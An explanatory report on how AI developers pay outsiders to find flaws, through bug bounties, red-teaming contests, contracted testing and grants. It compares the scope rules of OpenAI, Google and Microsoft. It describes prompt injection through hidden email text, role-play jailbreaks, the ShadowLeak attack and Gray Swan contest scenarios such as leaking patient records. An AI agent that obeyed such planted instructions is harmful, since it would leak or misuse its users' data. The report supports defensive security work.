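# Paying Outsiders for AI Safety Work: Bug Bounties and Incident-Response Contracts

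## What developers pay outsiders for, and the terms used

AI developers pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems before anyone is harmed, and to help when a system has caused harm or come close to it. The best-known arrangement for finding flaws is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. The practice comes from computer security, where software makers use it to find vulnerabilities in their products. For help after an incident, a developer can sign a retainer, a contract made in advance that secures an outside firm's help.

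Bounties and retainers divide risk differently. A bounty hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing, whereas a firm on retainer is paid to have people ready to respond, even on a Sunday, preserve the logs and work out what happened. Developers can also bring in outside testers without offering a bounty. For example, researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems join OpenAI's own in testing OpenAI's AI infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*.

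The two kinds of work differ in whether something has already gone wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI problems, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. Bounty rules tend to define a security vulnerability more narrowly, as a flaw that lets someone read, change or do what they are not authorised to. Much of the argument over what AI developers should pay for is about how far beyond that definition they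 should go.

### Four flaws in one email agent

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent reads and summarises a user's emails, and writes and sends replies. Four things could go wrong with it.

| Kind of flaw | What happens | Who sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | A fault in the developer's website lets one customer open another customer's inbox summaries by altering a web address. | An intruder |
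| Prompt injection | A stranger sends the user an email with instructions in invisible white text. The agent reads them and forwards the user's bank letters to the stranger. | An outsider who never touches the user's account |
| Jailbreak | The user dresses up a request as a scene from a play, and the agent writes a fraudulent email that its developer meant it to refuse. | The user |
| Safety flaw | The user types "clear out my old mail", and the agent permanently deletes the only copies of the user's tax records. | Nobody with bad intentions |

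Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is input that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse. A safety flaw, by far the broadest of these terms, is a way to make an AI system cause harm, whether or not it breaches access rights. The jailbreak in the table is a safety flaw. So is the prompt injection, which is also a security vulnerability because it gives a stranger letters he had no right to read. The deleted tax records fit awkwardly into a traditional bounty because the agent had permission to delete mail.

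A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's refusals across many different harmful requests. It matters far more than a trick that yields one fraudulent email, because whoever holds it can move from fraud to malware to poisons without needing a new method. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000.

### The parties

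The developer owns the system and sets the rules. The researcher is whoever finds the flaw, and may be a student working alone or a team at a security company. Developers often deal with researchers through a platform, a company that hosts programmes for many developers and handles submissions and rewards. Anthropic takes reports through the platform HackerOne, and OpenAI through Bugcrowd.

Many developers don't offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviews the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% ran a bounty. Roughly 16% had only a vulnerability disclosure policy, meaning published rules for reporting flaws with no promise of payment. Another 21 companies gave an address for reports and little else, and the remaining 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws.

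Every programme's rules set a scope, meaning the products, flaw types and test methods it accepts. The rules may also offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who follow them. The rules OpenAI posted on Bugcrowd withheld safe harbour from anyone who used threats or extortion to get a response. Some developers also run invited campaigns, which are time-limited bounties open only to selected researchers.

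After an incident, a response firm works for the developer, typically in confidence, and its first job is to stop the damage. A non-profit investigator may examine the same logs for a different purpose. An independent investigation is an inquiry by outsiders who reach and publish their own conclusions. If the developer keeps the right to edit or suppress the findings, the work is ordinary consultancy, regardless of the investigators' reputation.

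Reports of flaws and reports of incidents mostly go through different channels. In their survey, Longpre and colleagues found that the bounty channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted reports of vulnerabilities in those companies' own systems, while public registries such as the AI Incident Database accepted reports of hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents involving any developer. Many of the AI researchers they spoke with did not know that the developers' channels existed.

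### The path of a report

The prompt injection in the table closely matches a real case involving ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web, or a user's inbox if connected, and writes up what it finds. In 2025 three researchers at the security firm Radware showed that an attacker could steal information through the agent by sending the victim an email, without the victim clicking on anything, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

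Radware submitted its report through Bugcrowd on 18 June, according to Paganini's timeline in *ShadowLeak*. Submission forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A short form brings in more reports, but each takes longer to check. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a repair team needs to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (website, programming interface or someone else's product), yet most forms ask only for the model's name.

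Triage comes next, and it means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. Bugcrowd passed Radware's report to OpenAI within a day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack the same day. Reliability helps because a language model may respond differently to the same input, and a triager who cannot reproduce an attack has little basis for judging the report.

It can be hard to tell whether a data leak from an AI system is real. A model can invent a medical record that looks exactly like a stranger's, so a researcher who sees one on screen may have found a serious leak or nothing. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes this ambiguity in a report to OpenAI about other people's health data appearing in ChatGPT. By his own account, triage failed at first, and OpenAI accepted the report only after the submission threads had been reopened. Bugcrowd's page lists the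 report as "resolved", with a priority of P1, the highest of five levels, and a reward of $2,000.

The other three checks depend more on the rules. OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration, so anyone who reported the same vulnerability later got no credit. It took its initial severity ratings from Bugcrowd's standard scale but could change the rating and reward at its sole discretion, though it would explain any downgrade to the researcher. Findings rated P5, the lowest severity, earned no money.

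The valid rate is the share of submitted reports that triage confirms, and it largely determines what a programme costs to run. If one report in ten is valid, staff must read ten reports for each one they can use, and the programme pays a reward only for that one.

A developer may repair a flaw before or after paying for the report, and may not tell the researcher until later. OpenAI fixed the flaw Radware reported in early August without telling the firm. It acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the first submission. Researchers normally wait for the repair before publishing. OpenAI asked them to keep details confidential until it authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Fixing one flaw does not prevent other attacks of the same kind. Paganini quotes a stronger remedy, which is to monitor continuously whether the agent's actions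 still match what its user wanted.

### From a question in 2018 to OpenAI's exclusion in 2023

The idea of paying people to find flaws in AI systems appeared in print well before chatbots were worthwhile targets. In an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) briefly discussed "AI-Specific Exploit Bounties". They made no firm recommendation, but asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer their own, and whether governments or philanthropists could pay where a vendor would not, for instance for open-source software that nobody sells. In a neighbouring passage they raised what proved to be the most important question, which was what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

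In December 2018, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. This was the earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues found in the policies they traced.

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* took up the proposal and recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argued that much of what the public knew about harms from AI came from academics and journalists who had little access to the systems and often had poor relations with the companies. Computer security had begun with the same hostility, and bounties had eased it by paying researchers and giving companies time to repair a flaw before it became public. The paper added that developers who offer bounties must still look for problems themselves before release.

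Twitter ran the first well-known bounty for algorithmic bias. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* recounts that users complained in October 2020 that the site's photo-cropping software treated people unequally, and that the company's own analysis confirmed it. Twitter (2021) then invited outsiders to look for further harms and took entries through HackerOne from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Entrants received the code behind the cropping model, and the winners shared $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). The winning entry used a tool that altered faces until the model was less likely to crop them out. Younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine faces did better, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment's openness but thought it fell far short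 of addressing the harms of algorithmic bias.

The cropping algorithm was also a fairly low-risk subject for an experiment. Twitter had already begun showing ordinary photographs uncropped that May, so entrants could not embarrass a product the company still depended on. The contest offered prizes for one week, with no standing offer to pay for findings. Still, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) observed that AI bounties to date had largely dealt with fairness and algorithmic bias.

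On 11 April 2023, OpenAI opened a security bounty covering ChatGPT on Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). SecurityWeek reported that two researchers had earlier reported flaws in ChatGPT, including one that let an attacker read other people's chats, but neither received a reward because OpenAI had no bounty at the time.

At launch, OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The exclusion covered jailbreaks and getting the model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things. OpenAI directed such reports to a separate form that carried no reward. It would still pay for a model issue that had a directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service, and it said that in very limited cases it might reward academic research on model safety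 and related concerns.

This reasoning has some merit, because jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently than ordinary software bugs. If a web server shows a user someone else's inbox, an engineer can find the faulty line, change it and confirm that the flaw is gone. If a role-play prompt gets a model to write a fraudulent email, the developer may have to retrain the model or build a filter around it, and a differently worded role-play may still work the next day. A company that paid for each new wording could therefore keep paying indefinitely.

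Difficulty of repair doesn't fully explain why developers exclude jailbreaks, because prompt injection is also hard to fix and developers treat it quite differently. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, ten put prompt injection in scope and four ruled it out, while three put jailbreaks in scope and eight ruled them out. These numbers are small, but the gap is wide. A better explanation is who gets hurt. One of Google's stated reasons for rejecting jailbreaks was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas an attacker who injects a prompt through an email steals from someone else. That distinction works well when a jailbreak produces rude language, but not when it produces a recipe for harming third parties. In that case a developer has good reason to pay for the report, even though no one has broken into anything.

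Rethink Priorities, in a report written in the first half of 2023, suggested two ways to run such safety bounties: open contests with a panel of judges, and private invitations for trusted bug hunters. OpenAI later used private invitations for bounties on jailbreaks in dangerous subjects. In March 2026 it also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for some harms that involve no security vulnerability, but jailbreaks remained excluded (OpenAI, 2026). The original security programme continued and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by then, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its top payout has since risen to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security (2026).

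## Choosing how to pay: by result, by time, by prize, or not at all

OpenAI has paid outsiders in five ways, several of them at once. Besides its open bounty, it periodically runs invitation-only campaigns for "certain harm types" such as biological risks in GPT-5, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). It has held a prize contest in which more than 600 teams competed for shares of a fixed $500,000 pool, according to Holistic AI, one of the winners. It has also hired a security firm to test its systems under contract, and it gives research grants.

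These arrangements differ most in who bears the loss when a search finds nothing. Bounty hunters go unpaid, but a developer that hires testers under contract pays them anyway. A grant also funds work that may lead nowhere, though it may not cover the researcher's time. In a contest, most entrants earn nothing, and the sponsors know their maximum payout in advance.

### What an hour of searching pays

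Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a skilled researcher thinks she has a 2% chance of finding one in 100 hours. Her expected reward is $500 (2% of $25,000), or $5 an hour. A contract at $150 an hour would pay her $15,000 for the same time, whatever she found. For the prize to match that, she would need a 60% chance of success, or the developer would have to offer $750,000.

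Under the same assumptions, paying by result looks very attractive to the developer. If 50 researchers each search for 100 hours, and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. A developer that pays only the first finder can expect to spend about $15,900 for 5,000 hours of work, or a little over $3 an hour. Buying those hours under contract would cost $750,000.

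Some people still enter. A researcher whose method worked on another model may rate her chances far above 2%. Others enjoy the work or want to learn it. Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer profiled in Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, began breaking models for fun and earned $10,000 in almost a year of contests, an average of less than $10 for each of the more than 1,000 challenges he had taken on.

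Hackers also work for reputation. Walshe and Simpson observed in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* that many work without a promise of money because a good record on a platform brings invitations to private programmes. This partly explains why an unpaid disclosure policy brings in any reports. Such a policy is a sensible minimum for hearing about flaws that people find by chance, but it gives hardly anyone a reason to spend 100 hours looking.

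People who can already earn $150 an hour are the most likely to stay away from the $25,000 prize. Yet if they tried and failed to find a jailbreak, their failure might be the most reassuring.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

If only five people enter and each has a 2% chance of winning, there is about a 90% chance that nobody wins. If the system is much weaker and each entrant has a 10% chance, there is still a 59% chance that nobody wins. The prize would probably go unclaimed in both cases, so the developer learns very little from an unclaimed prize about how strong its system is.

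With 100 entrants, the weaker system would almost certainly be broken, while the stronger one would survive about 13% of the time. An unclaimed prize would therefore be meaningful evidence that the system is not the weaker one. But these figures hold only if entrants' chances are independent. People who try the same published tricks tend to fail together, so 100 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent entrants.

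Economists of computer security have tried to use rewards to measure how secure a product is. In 2004 Ozment analysed Schechter's proposal for a reward that changes over time, so that the price at which someone reports a flaw gives a relative measure of the product's security. By this reasoning, a $25,000 reward that goes unclaimed for a long time suggests that finding a flaw takes more than $25,000 worth of effort. This follows only if capable people know about the offer, are allowed to enter and expect the developer to pay. Ozment thought Schechter's concept had some fundamental problems.

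An open bounty gives the weakest evidence of safety because the developer sees the reports but not the searches that failed. In an invited campaign, the developer at least knows who took part and can ask them to record their hours and methods. A contract can require that record.

### The Gray Swan contest

A contest on a dedicated platform can count failures automatically. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its co-sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

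In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants used a web page to attack agents built on 22 models, whose names were hidden. The organisers released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant had to extract someone else's record. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the entrant had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real patient or customer was at risk. Automated judges ruled on submissions quickly, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

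Almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. They broke every model repeatedly. They did far better when they planted instructions in material the agent would read than when they attacked it directly in conversation.

Because the platform logged every chat, the organisers could compare how often attacks succeeded against each model. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1,613 successes in 110,089 chats (1.47%) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, the most resistant model. Llama 3.3 70B was the least resistant, with attacks succeeding in 6.49% of chats. A bounty would have recorded only the successes, so nobody could have told whether a model with few of them was resistant or had been attacked less often.

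The prize money came to $171,800, and Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the organisers divided it:

| Share of the pool | What earned it |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | A high rank by number of successes, in a single wave or overall |
| $45,000 | Each success, with the money split equally among them |
| $25,800 | Being first to break a given model on all of a wave's targets ($300 each time) |
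| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first success ($100 each for the first 50) |

The top ten entrants also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Anyone who earned less than $100 had to carry the money over to a later contest.

Gray Swan paid 161 people. The top ten received about $53,700 in total, nearly a third of the pool, and the largest individual sum was $9,262. The person who won it would have earned as much per hour as on a $150-an-hour contract only if they worked fewer than 62 hours that month. The sponsors paid about $2.77 in prizes per successful attack, and the co-sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks to use in testing later models.

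The contest had limits as a test of products. An attack on a simulated pharmacy may not work on a real one, where other software could block the sale. The rules also banned automated tools, which a real attacker could use. The top five entrants tied at 924 successes, probably because they had no targets left.

Gray Swan has since held more contests. In the one reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 chats. Attackers again succeeded at least once against every model, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. If a model had withstood that many attempts, its developer would have had a null result worth publishing.

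The prizes have grown too, from $40,000 at Gray Swan's first contest in 2024 to a pool of $300,000 reported by Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The targets are also becoming more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the co-sponsor Reflection, describes a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a working product.

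### Paying for time

A developer would not give 2,000 strangers access to its corporate network, so it needs testers under contract for some systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps would continuously simulate attacks on the company's corporate, cloud and production systems. One aim was to improve OpenAI's ability to detect intruders. A bounty does little to test this because bounty hunters report a way in without going further, so the developer needs a hired team that can break in and see whether anyone notices.

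A contract takes time to negotiate, but it lets the developer schedule testing for a particular period, such as the month before a launch. Testers paid by the hour earn the same however productive they are, and a small team brings fewer ideas than a crowd. The public may also learn nothing from the work. OpenAI's announcement gave no fee, hours or findings for SpecterOps, so readers cannot tell how much assurance the testing provides.

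Grants also pay for time, but usually for research that the funder does not direct day to day. OpenAI set up its Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million, to be awarded in units of $10,000 as cash, API credits (prepaid use of its models) or equivalent support. By March 2025 it had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, on subjects including prompt injection and secure code generation. An applicant's chance of funding was therefore below 3%, not much better than the researcher's chance at the $25,000 prize, but a rejected applicant loses the time it takes to write a proposal rather than the 100 hours spent pursuing the prize.

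The form of the grant affects who can take it. In *Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits and sought teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Credits are useful to a team that already has salaries, but they don't pay an independent researcher's rent. Grants of this kind also provide little evidence about the safety of the funder's own products, since most of the money supports defences for other people's systems.

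### Bounties compared with salaries

The usual argument for bounties is that they cost less than staff, and it rests largely on studies of ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 Firefox bounties, or $3,000 each. Most recipients received only one reward.

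The Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes each cost about as much as one employee. According to Network Computing, researchers estimated that a browser security developer cost around $500 a day, while Chrome paid $485 a day in rewards and Firefox paid $658. They concluded that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring. The wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how many flaws one employee is assumed to find.

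Walshe and Simpson later studied 212 programmes on HackerOne, using data from December 2018 and January 2019. The average programme cost $83,950 a year and brought in 156 valid reports, about 13 of them critical. Hiring a software engineer in London cost $65,133 for the first year, so the average programme cost more than one engineer but less than two. They warned that this comparison was of limited use without a measure of how many flaws an engineer finds. Their programme figure also appears to include only rewards, not the cost of staff to read the reports.

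People with a commercial interest have argued both for bounties and for hiring consultants instead. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found support for the cost-effectiveness of bounties in data from HackerOne, where Ng worked. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), published by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, argued that because a few elite hunters do most of the work, companies should hire them as consultants. HackerOne's chief executive disputed the data behind that argument in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, but agreed that hackers' output is very uneven. Walshe and Simpson's figures support this, with the top 100 users having submitted 40,690 of HackerOne's almost 72,000 reports.

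A company may be better off using both bounties and staff. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, found that outside hunters and internal teams discover significantly different kinds of vulnerability. A company that replaced one with the other would miss some of what it used to catch.

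These results probably also apply to conventional security vulnerabilities in AI products, such as the faulty web address that exposes another customer's inbox. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, almost two years after launch, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). That is a little over 100 a year, compared with 156 valid reports at the average programme Walshe and Simpson studied.

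Payment by result works badly for jailbreaks and prompt injections because there is no obvious unit to count. The Gray Swan contest's cost of $2.77 per success can't be compared directly with the cost of a Chrome bounty, which was about 400 times higher. A Chrome bounty generally paid for a distinct fault that an engineer could repair, whereas many of the contest's successes were variations on one another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* identified clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least five scenarios and on more than one model. A fairer measure would be the cost of each distinct method that the developer then blocked.

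The salary side of the comparison is also changing. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan in which purpose-built AI agents were better than most human professionals at breaking into a real organisation's systems, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells automated testing, so it stands to benefit from that finding. If it holds up, though, a developer should run such agents first and pay people for what the agents miss.

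### Which arrangement to use

A developer that is close to launch and has nobody free to read reports should start with contracted testing, because a new bounty can bring in many reports at once. Walshe and Simpson found that the delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 vulnerabilities within a week of opening its programme. Once the developer can handle that many reports, an open bounty is a cheaper way than contracted testing to keep people looking.

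| What the developer needs | Arrangement | Who bears the cost of finding nothing | When work starts | Access outsiders need | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hear about flaws people stumble on | Disclosure policy, no payment | The finder | Whenever someone notices a flaw | The public product | Almost nothing |
| A continuing search for repairable flaws | Open bounty | Researchers | Often within days | An ordinary account | Little, as the number of searchers is unknown |
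| Specialists to attempt dangerous jailbreaks | Invited campaign | Researchers, apart from the cost of selecting them | After selection | The target model, sometimes before release | Something, if participants log their hours and methods |
| A comparison of models under heavy attack | Prize contest | Mostly entrants; sponsors pay to run it | On a fixed date, after the organisers build the tests | A web page with simulated tools, or a test copy of the product | A good deal, if many people made varied attempts |
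| A test of internal systems, or results by a deadline | Contracted testing | The developer | On the agreed date | Internal systems, under confidentiality | That known testers failed after a known effort |
| New methods or defensive tools | Research grant | The funder, and researchers whose time it doesn't cover | After applications and review | Often only API credits | That one approach failed, but little about the product |

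## Deciding which reports qualify

A developer that pays by result has to define which results qualify. This is fairly easy for ordinary software, because a vulnerability usually works every time and has a cause that an engineer can remove. Many flaws in AI systems have neither property, so developers judge reports by some mix of five criteria: whether the flaw causes material harm, whether staff can reproduce it, whether it has a discrete fix, whether it is new, and whether it affects anyone besides the person who found it.

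### Applying the tests when answers vary

Because a model's output varies, an attack that worked for the researcher may fail for the staff checking it. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the staff then can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts. If it does work that rarely, staff who try it 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

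Changes to the model make confirming a reported flaw even harder. Google found that closely related models can answer the same query differently, and that a flaw may disappear and return as the model's training changes. Even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to confirm the flaw. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers include the ID of the conversation in which they found the flaw, which presumably helps staff look up what the model received.

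A required success rate gives researchers a definite target, but staff need many attempts to check reliably whether an attack meets it. Suppose a developer requires an attack to work at least half the time, and staff try it ten times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% will fail 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, both error rates fall below 3%.

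The success rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. An attacker who emails 10,000 people with a 5% success rate steals from about 500 of them. If he targets one person and each email has an independent 10% chance of working, 20 emails give him an 88% chance that at least one works. A sensible threshold for the success rate would be low wherever attackers can easily make many attempts.

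Staff need evidence of material harm beyond the model's own account, because a model can output made-up results for a program it never ran. OpenAI requires researchers who claim to have escaped ChatGPT's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs code, to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. Its rules show what that output looks like inside the sandbox, for comparison. Harm done by an agent is often easier to confirm, because a deleted file or a forwarded letter leaves a trace outside the conversation.

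Novelty can mean that nobody has reported the flaw before, or that the model provides something people could not get elsewhere. Google (2023) applied both meanings in its first criteria for AI reports, which excluded issues it already knew about and harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online.

The usual rule of paying only the first reporter works badly for jailbreaks. A role-play set in a theatre and another set in a prison may exploit the same weakness, and Google found it hard to write rules for when two jailbreaks count as duplicates. A developer that misjudges this may pay twice for one discovery or turn away a researcher who has found something new.

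Random output also makes it hard to confirm a fix. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, so 20 straight failures after a repair don't prove that the repair worked.

A developer can still pay for a report when the problem has no discrete fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google noted that such risks are often inherent to the feature, so the remedy is usually to limit exploitation at scale rather than switch the feature off, but it put any abuse risk in its covered services in scope.

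When a model's output varies, the easiest question to settle is whether a flaw affects anyone beyond the tester's own session, because the answer depends on who is exposed and not on what the model writes. The test is crude, though, and may exclude jailbreaks that endanger third parties and agents that destroy their own users' files.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, applies versions of all these tests, but different ones to different flaws. Its only numerical threshold is for prompt injection. An attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and this must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI didn't specify the number of attempts in its announcement, so a researcher whose attack works about half the time can't be sure it will pass.

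Two other kinds of agent behaviour qualify without a stated success rate. The first is a disallowed action performed at scale on OpenAI's website, and the second is any other potentially harmful action, provided the report shows "plausible and material harm". The second category is the broadest in the programme because it does not require an attacker or a breach of access rights. Researchers may also test risks involving MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data) if they obey the terms of service of any third party involved.

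The rest of the programme protects OpenAI's business at least as much as its users. It covers model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. It also covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a suspension. There is a safety argument for paying for reports of these account flaws, because a banned fraudster who regains access can resume the fraud even if he hasn't read anyone's data.

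If a flaw lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to its older Security Bug Bounty. The email agent's faulty web address would belong there. A prompt injection that leaks a user's bank letters could plausibly go to either programme. Staff from both programmes triage the submissions and may move a report between them. This is sensible because a researcher shouldn't lose a reward for choosing the wrong form.

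OpenAI described its exclusion of jailbreaks in two ways that do not quite match. It first put jailbreaks out of scope, except in its private campaigns. It then excluded "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. The second wording may not exclude a jailbreak that reliably produced effective new malware, since that would have a demonstrable impact, although the first wording does.

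Such a jailbreak might still earn money under OpenAI's case-by-case exception, which covers flaws outside the listed categories that open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The malware jailbreak would probably not meet either condition, because its victims need not be OpenAI's users and a slightly different prompt might get around the fix. It would be wise to ask OpenAI before spending weeks on such a flaw.

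### Google, Microsoft and Red Hat

Google decides which reports qualify mainly by what the attack does to its victim. Its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It also covers theft of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

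SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections were out of scope. This seems to conflict with the list, since prompt injection is an obvious way to leak a victim's data. The most likely explanation is that Google does not pay for simply manipulating a model's output, but does pay when the manipulation has one of the listed effects. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three of them, which fits this explanation.

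Google wants researchers to report harmful content through the feedback tools in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these tools capture the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Capturing these details is a good way to make reports reproducible, but it doesn't explain why the reports should earn nothing, because a bounty form could collect the same details.

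The narrow scope may have helped keep Google's AI reports manageable. In its first year of offering rewards for flaws in generative AI, Google received more than 140 reports. About one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to that of its wider bounty programme. Researchers still wanted Google to include jailbreaks, and it planned to give some researchers grants to study how to measure a jailbreak's impact and recognise duplicates.

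Google has other bounties that may cover an AI flaw. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the Chrome programme now has reward categories for AI features, so a researcher who finds a flaw in the browser's built-in assistant should check there too.

Microsoft also considers the effect on other people, and it publishes severity levels. It rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the user must click something. The Copilot bounty excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and attempts to extract the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model. The exclusions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, are nearly identical.

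Researchers report harmful content to Microsoft through the same reporting portal, but select "AI derived harm". Microsoft's staff decide whether each of these reports is in scope for investigation but do not rate its severity. The categories include hate speech, unfair treatment of particular groups, and information on chemical or biological weapons that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft considers how detailed the model's response is and whether people could find the information elsewhere. However, the Copilot bounty lists content-related issues as typically earning no award.

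Two of the Copilot bounty's other exclusions could surprise a researcher. Microsoft may decline to pay for a vulnerability if it is already investigating broad mitigations for that pattern, and outsiders have no obvious way to know which patterns those are. It also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, where a jailbreak would usually be out of scope. The Copilot rules launched in October 2023, and Microsoft had revised them 15 times by April 2026, so researchers should reread them before submitting.

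Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, draws the sharpest line between security vulnerabilities and AI safety issues. Its published ratings cover AI flaws that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. It classes unexpected behaviour that affects none of these, and falls outside the model's documented purpose, as an AI safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Companies can also rate the same kind of harm differently. Red Hat gives a moderate rating to flaws that let attackers steal other users' data from a model, whereas Microsoft can rate such a theft as critical.

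### Four reports about the email agent

Suppose OpenAI, Google or Microsoft had made the email agent described at the start of this report, researchers reported its four flaws, and the prompt injection worked in 7 of the researcher's 20 attempts. The table gives the likely outcome under each company's rules.

| Report | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a web address opens another customer's inbox summaries | Accepted, under the security programme | Accepted | Accepted as a fault in access control |
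| Hidden text in an email makes the agent forward bank letters, in 7 of 20 attempts | Rejected unless the researcher can make it more reliable | Accepted if staff can reproduce it | Accepted if staff can reproduce it, and critical if the victim need not act |
| A role-play prompt produces a fraudulent email | Rejected; goes to an unpaid form | Rejected; goes to product feedback | Rejected; goes to the content route |
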